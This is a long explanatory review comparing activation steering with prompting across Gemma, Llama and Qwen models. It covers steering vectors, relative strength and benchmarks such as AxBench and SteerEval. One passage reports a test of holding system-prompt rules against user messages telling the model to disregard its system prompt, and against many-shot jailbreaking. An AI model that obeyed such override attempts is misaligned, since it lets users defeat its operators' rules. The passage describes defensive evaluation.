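# How model size and instruction tuning change the balance between steering and prompting

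## What are prompting and steering, and how could the balance between them shift?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. To make a model behave in a particular way, such as answering more formally or no longer flattering its users, people usually write it an instruction. This is a form of prompting, which means controlling a model through its input text, including worked examples and system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation). Activation steering, or "steering" for short, instead changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, usually by adding a vector to them.

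Researchers disagree about whether prompting or steering works better. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 130 papers and concludes that methods acting on a model's internal representations tend to control behaviour more effectively than prompting, though these methods include weight edits as well as steering. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares prompting and steering on the same concepts and finds that prompting outperforms every steering method on average. Both results could be right, because models differ in size and in how much instruction tuning they have had, and either difference could shift the balance.

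### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer reads the vector at every token position, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The vector after any given layer is therefore the sum of the original token's vector and everything the layers so far have added. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe this process and name the running total the residual stream. Each vector is hundreds of numbers long in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones.

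A layer makes two such additions. The first comes from attention, which moves information between positions. It runs in one direction only, as Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread*: the state at a position can draw on earlier positions and never on later ones. The second comes from a feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Writing h for the residual stream at some layer, the step to the next layer is

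h(next) = h + attention output + feed-forward output.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

A prompt enters the model at the first layer as extra tokens. Its effect then depends entirely on the model's own weights, and attention has to carry the instruction from its position in the text to the position where the answer forms. Steering instead adds a vector to the residual stream partway through the layers. This works because each layer adds its output to the stream, where, as Elhage and colleagues point out, information persists unless a later layer actively deletes it. The same is true of a vector added from outside.

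### The steering operation

The standard form of steering is one line:

h ← h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, the direction meant to bring out a concept or behaviour, and α is the steering strength that multiplies it. A negative α pushes away from the concept. Steering also requires choosing a layer, a choice with large effects in deep models, and the token positions that receive the vector. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) adds the vector at every position of the prompt. Others add it only from the start of the answer.

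The simplest way to find v is difference-in-means. Taimeskhanov and colleagues give a typical recipe. They had a model write 500 responses under a system prompt demanding some trait, such as joy or evil, and collected 500 more without it, either by demanding the opposite trait or by letting the model generate from an empty prompt. They then ran both sets through the model, recorded the residual stream at one layer, averaged it over the tokens of each response and over the responses in each set, and subtracted:

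v = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it).

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share and leaves the differences between them, ideally just the concept. If the joyful responses also happen to be shorter or more informal, the vector will include some of that too.

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) deals with part of this problem by using each question twice, once with an answer that shows the behaviour and once with the opposite answer. The average of the paired differences equals the difference of the averages, so the calculation is the same as before and only the choice of examples is stricter. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) built CAA vectors from 204 to 900 such pairs, depending on the behaviour. Vectors can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to split activations into many sparse features, each of which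 can serve as a steering vector.

Steering assumes that a model encodes a concept as a direction, so that moving along the direction gives more of the concept. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. It holds well enough for steering to work, but it may not hold equally well for every concept or model size.

### Base models, chat models and templates

Developers first train a model only to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which produces a base model. If a base model receives a question, it may answer it or list five more questions, since both can follow a question in internet text. Instruction tuning is further training that turns the base model into a chat model, which follows instructions and holds a conversation. This training usually has several stages. Laubrock describes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues,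 followed by stages such as direct preference optimisation, in which it learns to prefer the better of two candidate answers.

Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, emphasizes that a chat model still works by continuing text. The model receives the conversation as one sequence of tokens. A chat template adds special markers to show whether each message comes from the system prompt, the user or the assistant. A final marker opens the assistant's turn, which makes a reply the most likely continuation. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead. Even chat models made from the same base model can use different markers, as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B do with Mistral 7B as their base. Using the wrong markers makes performance drastically worse.

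Chat models are trained to follow instructions in a prompt, whereas a prompt to a base model has to be text whose natural continuation is the wanted behaviour. Steering applies the same operation to h in both. The chat template still affects steering because it adds token positions between the user's words and the answer. Earlier studies that Laubrock reviews suggest that much of what chat training adds is concentrated at those tokens, so two testers who steer the same chat model at different positions may be testing rather different things.

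### How a gap can widen

We can test whether the balance shifts by scoring each model on the same task, once with prompting and once with steering, and comparing the scores across model sizes. The gap is the prompting score minus the steering score. It can widen because prompting improves, steering weakens, or both. It can also widen while steering improves, if prompting improves more. The scores below are invented and use a scale from 0 to 100.

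| Model (invented scores) | Prompting | Steering | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Large model, if only prompting improves | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Large model, if only steering weakens | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Large model, if prompting improves and steering weakens | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Large model, if both improve, prompting faster | 80 | 40 | 40 |

The gap between prompting and steering doubles in every case, but the cases have quite different implications for whether to use steering on the large model. Steering is close to useless if it scores 10, but if it scores 40, it works better than it did on the small model, and prompting has simply improved more. These cases look the same in a study that reports only which method scored higher, or by how much.

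Scores also depend on how thoroughly the tester searched. A steering score comes from the best strength and layer the tester tried, and a prompting score comes from the particular prompt used. If a tester checks two layers in a small model and two in a model three times as deep, the steering score may drop only because the search covered a smaller share of the layers. A ceiling on scores can instead hide growth in prompting's lead, because once prompting scores 95 out of 100, further improvement can add little to its score.

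### Relative strength

The same multiplier α can steer one model strongly and another weakly, because the effect depends on the length of the added vector relative to the length of the activation it is added to. This ratio is the relative strength, ‖αv‖ / ‖h‖, where v is the steering vector, h is the activation, and a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the steering vector has length 10 after multiplication by α, adding it to an activation of length 50 is a 20% change, while adding it to one of length 200 is a 5% change.

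Activation lengths do differ this much. An early Alignment Forum post, *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, estimated that they grow about 4.5% per layer in GPT2-XL, or roughly eightfold over its 48 layers. *Angular Steering* (2025) found exponential growth with depth in every model tested, with different growth patterns even within one model family. Lengths can also vary a good deal within a single layer. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports fairly uniform lengths at middle and later layers in Llama and Qwen models, but much larger variation at most layers in Gemma models.

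*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) found no predictable order in the differences between model sizes, although activations should get longer predictably with width if their typical entries stay the same size (a vector four times as wide is then twice as long). Across five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the length of the raw difference-in-means vector ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the activation's length, with no clean dependence on size. Testing all five at one fixed α therefore gives each model a different dose, more or less at random. When the models were tested at one fixed α and one fixed layer, with a crude measure of success, steering seemed to get steadily stronger with size. Correcting any one of these three choices removed the trend.

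The remedy is to set α so that the added vector's length is a chosen fraction of the activation's length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does this for each token, testing fractions from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Raj uses the average length at the layer, which is simpler, but the relative strength then varies between tokens when their activation lengths differ a lot, as they do in Gemma. Neither method makes the comparison perfectly fair. Wu, Zhao and Chen caution that equal relative strength does not guarantee an equal effect on what the model does, so a good test still tries several strengths in each model.

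### The usable range

The usable range of steering is the set of strengths high enough to change the model's behaviour as wanted but not so high that the output becomes incoherent.

In a simplified model, Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve as the steering strength α grows, while the model's prediction error rises with the square of α near zero. Doubling a small α therefore roughly quadruples the added error. A normalisation step rescales the activations before the model turns them into token probabilities. As α grows without limit, the steering vector v outweighs everything else in the residual stream, the rescaling leaves only v's direction, and the output no longer depends on the prompt. The researchers mostly found these patterns in eleven real models, though some concept curves were irregular where punctuation took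 over the output.

Steering has a usable range only if the strength that produces the behaviour is lower than the strength that breaks the model. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that a behaviour appears at a relative strength of 0.1 and the text becomes incoherent at 0.4. Strengths between those values are usable. If in another model the behaviour appears only at 0.3 and the text becomes incoherent at 0.25, steering fails there, no matter how accurately the vector captures the concept. One way steering could weaken in larger models is for this range to narrow or disappear.

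The range of usable steering strengths looks wider or narrower depending on what counts as damage. Raj set a stricter standard than coherent text, allowing a strength only if accuracy on three standard multiple-choice tests fell by no more than a set limit. The study covered four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, each steered in two directions, for a total of 56 cases. With a limit of one percentage point, 32 cases had no strength, among those Raj tried, that was both useful and permissible. With a limit of three points, 55 of the 56 cases had one, and 40 of those 55 held up on new questions for both behaviour and accuracy. The one-point result is probably somewhat too pessimistic, since the rule counts statistical uncertainty as loss. The three-point result makes steering look better than it is, because the same settings lowered accuracy on grade-school arithmetic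 problems, which the limit did not cover, by about 10 points on average, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases.

### What else changes when size changes

Models with different parameter counts also differ in other ways. Developers make a model bigger by adding layers (depth), lengthening the residual stream (width), or both, in proportions that vary. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have nearly equal parameter counts, but the Qwen model has 28 layers and a residual stream of 3,584 numbers, while the Llama model has 32 and 4,096. A deeper model has more places to add a vector and more layers afterwards that can alter it. Models also differ in training data, in post-training (the instruction tuning that turns a base model into a chat model), and in release date, since developers of newer models can use what was learned in the meantime. A test that compares a 7-billion-parameter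 model from 2023 with a 70-billion-parameter model from 2025 varies depth, width, training data, post-training and release date at once, so any of them could explain a trend it finds.

Some comparisons hold part of this fixed.

| Comparison | Roughly fixed | Still varies |
|---|---|---|
| One family at several sizes | Developer, release date, data sources, post-training recipe | Depth, width, the individual training run |
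| A base model and its chat version | Parameter count, depth, width, pretraining data | Post-training |
| Models of one size from several developers | Parameter count | Nearly everything else |

Raj's four models are all the same size, so comparing them shows how much steering varies for reasons other than size. A trend across model sizes should be larger than this variation before anyone believes it.

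Comparing different sizes within a model family is the main way to study the effect of size, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Wu, Zhao and Chen note that the Qwen3 sizes are separate training runs, so a trend across them cannot isolate the effect of parameter count. Differences in post-training can also confound the comparison. They describe their Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, as base models, but according to *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a fully open model family, Qwen3 32B had no released base version. Unless one appeared later, the largest Qwen3 model in their set was a chat model, while the smaller ones were base models. Numerical precision is a smaller concern. Testers often run large models at reduced precision to fit them into memory, but when Wu, Zhao and Chen steered the 32-billion-parameter model with and without this reduction, the effect hardly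 changed.

Comparing base models with their chat versions is the cleanest way to test the effect of instruction tuning, but it doesn't test the effect of size. Laubrock used six such pairs, and for two of them the developers had also released checkpoints from the stages in between, so testers can see when a change appears. Olmo 3 comes with its data, code and intermediate checkpoints, and has instruction-tuned versions at 7 and 32 billion parameters, so a tester could vary both size and tuning within one documented family. Outsiders still can't test steering on the largest models, because it requires access to activations, which they have only for open models. Most public tests use models of 70 billion parameters or fewer.

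## Does prompting pull further ahead of steering as models grow?

Prompting pulls further ahead of steering between 2 and 9 billion parameters, at least on AxBench, the main benchmark that scores both methods. Both tend to improve with size there, but prompting improves more than most steering methods. Above 9 billion, the evidence is less clear. In tests up to 27 billion parameters, the gap grows slowly if at all, and in the one comparison that reaches 70 billion, steering does less damage to the larger model than to the smaller one. Only a handful of studies have scored both methods on the same models at more than one size. Most of them used Google's open Gemma models, and their results depend a good deal on how each study built its test.

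### How AxBench scores the two methods

Wu and colleagues released AxBench in January 2025 because no existing benchmark allowed direct comparison of the proposed steering methods. They ran it on the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B (the last number gives the parameters in billions) and steered each model at two layers, 10 and 20 in the smaller model and 20 and 31 in the larger. Each of these four sites has its own list of 500 concepts, such as "terms related to apple trees", taken from descriptions of SAE features at that layer. Each concept has 144 training examples, half of them responses that include the concept and half ordinary responses.

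In the test, the model must follow everyday instructions unrelated to a concept while also bringing that concept into its answers. Each concept gets ten instructions, five for choosing the steering strength and five for scoring. For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini writes a prompt telling the model to include the concept in its answers, and this prompt goes before the instruction.

An LLM judge then gives each answer three marks from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The answer's score is the harmonic mean of the marks:

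score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer scores 0 overall if any of its three marks is 0. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) give examples from their own run of the benchmark. When they steered Gemma-2-9B toward alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered correctly and added a warning about excessive drinking. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for a score of 1.5. When they steered it toward China and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model recommended sights in Beijing. The judge gave it 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so it scored 0. An average of 0.6 can therefore combine quite good answers with complete failures.

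### Two sizes of Gemma-2

Wu and colleagues also introduced a steering method called ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation finetuning). It uses gradient descent to learn one vector per concept that makes the steered model assign a high probability to the training responses that contain the concept. Difference-in-means needs no such training. The table compares these two methods and SAE steering with prompting.

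| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

Prompting's average score across the two lists rises from about 0.71 on the small model to 1.07 on the large one. ReFT-r1 at its better layer scores 0.633 and 0.630, respectively, and its gap to prompting at those layers grows from only 0.065 to 0.445. Difference-in-means and SAE steering gain a little at their better layers, but far less than prompting. The gap widens because prompting improves, and the larger model is about as steerable as the smaller one.

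Two sizes of one model family are not strong evidence of a trend, and the 2B and 9B models also had to express different concepts. The prompting scores give some idea of how much the choice of concepts matters. A prompt has no layer, so the two prompting scores for each model can differ only because of the concepts and the randomness of generation. They differ by 0.033 at 2B and by 0.003 at 9B. Both differences are small compared with the 0.36 rise from 2B to 9B, so the rise is probably not due to the 2B model having harder concepts.

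The choice of layers is a more serious problem. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42, so layer 20 is 77% of the way through the smaller model but 48% of the way through the larger one. Only two layers were tested in each model, and in both models all three steering methods in the table did worse at the later layer, so the 9B steering scores may well be too low.

### Better vectors, up to 27 billion parameters

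A few months later, several of the same researchers returned to the question in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025). ReFT-r1 is trained only to make the wanted responses likely, whereas chat models learn partly from preferences between pairs of answers. The paper introduced Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), which trains steering vectors with a preference objective.

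It uses two responses to the same instruction, one ordinary and one containing the concept. The researchers add the vector at a randomly chosen positive strength and adjust it so that the steered model prefers the response with the concept. They also adjust the vector so that the model prefers the ordinary response when they remove the component of the activations along the vector.

An earlier method, BiPO, was similar but kept the steered model close to the original one. RePS drops that constraint (hence "reference-free") because steering is often meant to produce responses that the original model would almost never give, such as a programming answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. RePS also gives the response with the concept extra weight when the unsteered model assigns it a very low probability. On the Gemma-2 models, RePS vectors scored between 0.6 and 0.9, compared with around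 0.2 for BiPO vectors.

The table sets the RePS vector beside prompting at every size tested. A negative gap means that steering won.

| Model and layer | Prompting | RePS vector | Gap | RePS as a share of prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.756 | −0.058 | 108% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.606 | 0.125 | 83% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.892 | 0.183 | 83% |
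| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.624 | 0.448 | 58% |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 1.486 | 1.230 | 0.256 | 83% |
| Gemma-3-27B, layer 24 | 1.547 | 1.269 | 0.278 | 82% |

Prompting leads steering by more at 12B and 27B than at 2B. The larger models' gap is about twice the gap at the 2B model's worse layer, and at the 2B model's better layer steering was ahead. Both methods improve with size, but prompting improves faster. Steering's best score on the smallest model is 0.756, and it reaches 1.269 on the largest. As a share of the prompting score, steering stays at a little over 80% in four of the six rows, and the only clear decline from 2B upwards comes from the layer-10 result. I would not rely on either measure alone, because a judge's marks from 0 to 2 have no natural unit.

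The two larger models in the table also belong to a newer generation, Gemma-3, and Wu and colleagues changed the test for them, so the results from 2B to 27B shouldn't be read as one smooth curve. To save computing time, they used 100 concepts instead of 500, drawn from the 9B model's layer-20 list. They also raised the limit on answer length from 128 to 768 tokens and searched more widely for good training settings, with 168 runs per method instead of 72.

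The prompting score rises by 0.41 from the 9B to the 12B model, a one-third increase in parameter count, but by only 0.06 from 12B to 27B, where the parameter count more than doubles. Most of the first jump must therefore come from the new generation or the new test. Comparing the 12B and 27B models isolates size best because both are Gemma-3. Between them, prompting gains 0.061 and steering gains 0.039, so the gap grows by 0.022, which could be noise with 100 concepts.

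A smaller test points the same way. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) compared prompting and steering as ways to make the chat versions of Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B explain things through analogies. The score was again a harmonic mean of three marks, but on a different scale. On 300 test prompts, prompting scored 4.54 at 9B and 4.62 at 27B, while steering scored 3.94 and 3.98. The gap therefore went from 0.60 to 0.64, in two models of the same generation and with the best layer chosen for each. The test covers one behaviour, so it adds only a little evidence, but it suggests that the gap does not keep growing as fast as it did between 2B and 9B.

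The RePS paper suggests that a steering method chosen on a small model may not work well on a larger one. Wu and colleagues also trained LoReFT, which edits the activations more flexibly by learning a change within a four-dimensional subspace, applied at four layers. At 2B, the RePS-trained version beat prompting on both concept lists, scoring 0.805 against 0.731 at layer 20. Its score then fell to 0.757 at 9B, 0.651 at 12B and 0.436 at 27B, where the plain vector scored 1.269. The researchers think a longer search for training settings might improve LoReFT's results. Still, it ranked first at one size and last at another, and anyone who tested only LoReFT would have concluded that steering gets much worse as models grow.

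### Suppressing a concept while the user fights back

The same vectors can also suppress a concept, and the comparison with prompting comes out differently in that case. Wu and colleagues rewrote the test instructions to elicit the concept, then tried to keep it out of the answers with either a system prompt or the steering vector at negative strength. They reversed the judge's concept score, so that an answer without the concept received 2.

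With a cooperative user, the system prompt outperformed steering at every size. Its lead over the RePS vector at the vector's better layer was 0.19 at 2B, 0.35 at 9B, 0.26 at 12B and 0.23 at 27B. Prompting did somewhat worse at this task on the Gemma-3 models than on the Gemma-2 models, scoring 1.45 on Gemma-2 9B and 1.26 on Gemma-3 27B.

The next test used 20 rules that a program could check, such as "include a telephone number in your response", and user messages that told the model to disregard its system prompt. Where there were two layers for the vector, the scores below use the better one.

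| Model | System prompt before the user's message | RePS vector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.774 | 0.808 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.561 | 0.952 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.427 | 0.870 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.275 | 0.734 |

The system prompt becomes less effective against attack with each increase in model size. The steering vector's effectiveness fluctuates but holds up overall, and its lead over the prompt grows from 0.03 to 0.46. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the attack itself being an instruction, so a model that follows instructions better also follows the attacker's better. A message cannot simply countermand the vector, because the vector is added to the activations and is not text.

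The result depends on the layer. At the later of the two layers, the vector did worse than the system prompt in both Gemma-2 models (0.557 at 2B and 0.518 at 9B). It also depends on where the instruction is placed, though not consistently. An instruction placed after the user's message did worse against this attack (0.135 for the 27B model). Against many-shot jailbreaking, where the user fills the prompt with many question-and-answer pairs that break the rule, an instruction placed last protected the 12B model about as well as steering did, although it sometimes leaked the system prompt to the user. These attacks were also written to defeat text instructions, and someone who knew that the developer was steering the model might find a different way around it. Still, for the narrow job of holding a rule against a hostile user, this is the one measure on which steering clearly gains on prompting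 as models get larger.

### Llama at 8 and 70 billion parameters

*Mind the Coherence Gap* covers the widest range of model sizes, though it is a much smaller project. Eitan Sprejer spent about a week in January 2025 comparing prompting with Auto Steer on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Auto Steer, a tool offered by the interpretability company Goodfire, took a goal in plain language ("be funny"), generated examples that did and did not fit it, found the SAE features that separated the two groups, and set those features to new values. Sprejer tested 10 goals with 30 prompts each. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 1 to 5 for coherence and from 1 to 5 for the wanted behaviour, with 3 meaning no change. For the prompting baseline, he just added the goal to the end of the prompt.

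Prompting matched or beat Auto Steer on behaviour for most goals at both sizes and did not lower coherence, while Auto Steer lowered it by about 0.6 points. Some of the failures were severe. When steered to be more creative and asked for a story about a magical forest, one model produced a stream of words like "ideas" and "creative", with a few mentions of trees. Sprejer asks readers to treat the numbers as directional, which seems right for 10 goals that he chose by hand. He also had Llama 70B pick three features from a list of ten. On the 70B model, this beat Auto Steer on both behaviour and coherence, so Auto Steer's poor results came partly from its choice of features.

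Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) then ran a larger version in *Mind the Performance Gap*, with 14 goals and 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects. They had the models reason in writing before answering, and the questions let them check whether the answers were still correct.

| Measure | 8B, prompting | 8B, Auto Steer | 70B, prompting | 70B, Auto Steer |
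|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (0 to 5) | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.11 | 3.57 |
| Coherence (up to 5) | 4.62 | 2.24 | 4.94 | 3.89 |
| Correct answers | 66% | 46% | 87% | 73% |

Here Auto Steer changed behaviour more than prompting did at both sizes, which reverses the earlier finding, but it also greatly reduced coherence. Relative to the models with no instruction and no steering, Auto Steer raised the behaviour score by a similar amount at both sizes (0.56 at 8B and 0.48 at 70B), while coherence fell by 2.33 at 8B and by less than half as much, 1.05, at 70B. Combining Auto Steer with prompting gave the strongest behaviour on the 8B model (3.86), but on the 70B model the combination (3.33) scored lower than Auto Steer alone.

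In this comparison, the balance moves a little toward steering as the model grows, which seems to contradict AxBench, but I think the prompting was too weak to support that conclusion. The instruction raised the behaviour score by 0.20 at 8B and by only 0.02 at 70B, which is strange for a model that follows instructions well. Part of the reason is that goals such as "professional" and "technical" score near the top on exam questions without being prompted, so the instruction could add little. Others, such as "humorous", fit poorly with a multiple-choice question, and the 70B model may have given the exam format priority over a single added line. In AxBench, a language model writes a full prompt for each concept, and a stronger prompt might have done better here too.

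The steering results have problems as well. Auto Steer sets its own strengths and the researchers did not vary them, so the coherence of 2.24 at 8B probably means that the tool overshot the usable range on that model. The relative strength may also differ between the two sizes, and the two models come from different Llama releases. The comparison therefore supports only a fairly limited finding, that with the same off-the-shelf tool, steering still had a poor tradeoff at 70B but a much better one than at 8B.

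### Broad goals and precise ones

The results above mix very different kinds of request, and the mix affects how large the gap looks. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SteerEval, a benchmark that specifies the same goal at three levels of precision. In the sentiment domain, for instance, the broadest goal is high enthusiasm, the middle one is a particular manner, celebratory emphasis, and the most precise is a particular word, "hooray". Each of the three domains (language features, personality and sentiment) has eight concepts per level. An LLM judge gives scores from 0 to 4, which are combined by harmonic mean as in AxBench.

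They tested chat models from three families, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged over the models and domains, the scores were:

| Method | Broad goal | Specified manner | Required wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, no examples | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Difference-in-means | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS vector | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

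Steering matches a plain instruction on broad goals, but prompting pulls ahead again when the prompt includes three worked examples, mainly on Qwen and Llama. When the goal is a particular wording, difference-in-means fails almost completely, and even the trained RePS vector gets less than half the score of an instruction. Increasing the steering strength did not reliably help. Xu and colleagues found that fluency and instruction following got worse, while the required words often still did not appear.

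Newer methods show a similar split. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* removes directions that other concepts share from difference-in-means vectors, and compares the resulting steering with prompting on three chat models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. Prompting scored higher on AxBench concepts, by 0.97 to 0.78 on Llama-3.1-8B and 1.03 to 0.84 on Gemma-2-9B. Steering scored higher on broad traits. For Gemma-2-9B it scored 89 against 77 on emotions and 82 against 70 on personality, out of 100. On a test of truthfulness it scored 92 against 72, and the prompt did worse than no intervention (80). The comparison favors steering because the prompt was a single short sentence, while the researchers tuned the steering settings for each concept. However, a 12-point lead on two quite different kinds of trait is hard to explain by that alone.

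AxBench's concepts come from SAE features and are often narrow, as Xu and colleagues point out. Narrow requests suit prompting best, so AxBench's averages probably overstate prompting's lead for someone who wants a warmer or more cautious model. It's less clear whether they also overstate how much that lead grows with model size. SteerEval covers one size range, so it can't show whether the lead grows on precise goals, broad ones, or both.

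### Was steering simply under-tuned?

Defenders of steering can object that AxBench tested poor vectors, and for SAEs they have a point. AxBench relied on descriptions of SAE features written by a language model, and a wrong description makes steering look bad even if the feature itself is fine. If a feature labeled "baseball" actually concerns tickets, steering with it will score poorly on baseball.

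In May 2026 Jørgensen and Hansen tested how much this mattered on Gemma-2-9B. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions, and looked for SAE features that were active on posts with a given tag and quiet elsewhere. After discarding rare tags and features with little influence on the model's output, they kept the 50 best matches. For each feature, they chose a steering strength from 20 candidates and scored the choice on held-out answers. They ran the procedure at layers 17 and 32 but tuned it only on layer 32, so layer 17 gave a fair check.

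SAE steering improved greatly but still did worse than prompting. On several forums it matched AxBench's LoRA baseline, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights. The paper's subtitle, that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines", refers to this result. The simple labels taken from the tags helped prompting too, presumably because "baseball" is easier for a model to act on than a convoluted feature description. SAE steering came close to prompting on the concept score alone, so the remaining gap is in following the instruction and staying fluent. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model, and expect prompting to remain hard to match because developers trained the model to respond to prompts.

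The study kept only the 50 best matches, which limits how far its results generalise. They show what good SAE features can do but are less informative about an arbitrary concept that a user might want, which may have no good feature. The researchers also could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well when they ran the procedure with a different set of SAEs. They used only one size of Gemma, so the study tests the level of AxBench's SAE scores but not how those scores change with model size.

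For the trend, we can use the fact that several methods have scores at layer 20 of both Gemma-2 models. The gap to prompting on those two lists was:

| Method | Gap at 2B | Gap at 9B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as tested in AxBench | 0.580 | 0.884 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.553 | 0.753 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.222 | 0.445 |
| RePS vector | 0.125 | 0.183 |

Better training greatly narrows the gap between steering and prompting. At 9B, a RePS vector scores nearly three times as much as a difference-in-means vector, though both are one direction added at one layer, so the original AxBench numbers were not the limit of what steering can do. Yet in every row the gap is larger at 9B than at 2B. Prompting also gained ground on Prompt Steering Replacement, the method in *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) that trains steering to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations. Its all-layer version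 beat prompting at both sizes, but its lead fell from 0.140 at 2B to 0.045 at 9B. Using layer 20 for both models if anything favours steering at 9B, because every method in the table did better at layer 10 on the 2B model. Under-tuning therefore explains much of the gap between steering and prompting, but rather little of its growth from 2B to 9B.

A method that wins on AxBench can still lose elsewhere, because three marks per answer do not cover everything that steering might disturb. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) evaluates steering methods on the same two Gemma-2 chat models and measures a broader range of side effects. The all-layer version of Prompt Steering Replacement raised concept expression by 1.20 points at 2B and 1.30 at 9B, with combined side effects of 0.11 and 0.12, so neither the benefit nor the harm changed much with size. With all the side effects counted, no steering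 method beat prompting on the overall trade-off between effect and harm at either size. Steering at low strength sometimes improved abilities that it was not aimed at. Methods that learn from training data generally did better than those that compute a vector directly from activations.

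## Why does prompting get stronger with size and instruction tuning?

Prompting scores rose between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, while most steering vectors barely improved. Instruction tuning probably explains more of prompting's strength than size does. A larger model has more capacity to follow a prompt, but without instruction tuning much of that capacity goes unused. Post-training makes models better at carrying out explicit requests, but it often makes them worse at adopting viewpoints that differ from their default.

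### From examples to commands

Because a base model may continue an instruction instead of obeying it, people control base models mostly with examples. To get a review labelled as positive or negative, they write several other reviews, each followed by its correct label, and put the unlabelled review last, so that a label is the most likely next word. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) note in *Spectrum Tuning* that before post-training, people needed such examples to get models to classify, translate or summarise reliably.

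A chat model needs no examples in its prompt. If a user writes "Is this review positive or negative? The battery died within a week.", it answers "negative". In supervised instruction tuning, each training example has a request in the user's position and a good answer in the assistant's, and the loss counts only errors in the answer. After many thousands of these examples, the model treats text in the user's or system's position as a command for the assistant's text to carry out, so a one-line instruction can replace a page of examples in the prompt.

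Instruction tuning can outweigh a huge difference in size, as *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) recounts. FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on more than 60 tasks described in plain language, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 kinds of task that FLAN had not been trained on. OpenAI then tuned GPT-3 models on human demonstrations and ratings to produce InstructGPT, and people preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the full GPT-3.

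Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied the same question across thousands of open models. For each amount of pretraining computation, they estimated the score that the top 2% of post-trained models reach and compared it with the scores of base models. Base models came fairly close to that score on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, but fell far below it on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check, such as "write more than 400 words".

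Base models' scores also did not rise reliably with more pretraining. Across six benchmarks, the score fell in 27 to 36% of steps from one base model to the next larger one, compared with 5 or 6% for the post-trained level. Pretraining computation is only a rough proxy for size, and the study is observational. Still, it suggests that greater size mainly raises what a model can do after tuning, which would explain why prompting improves with size in chat models.

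### Bigger models or newer ones?

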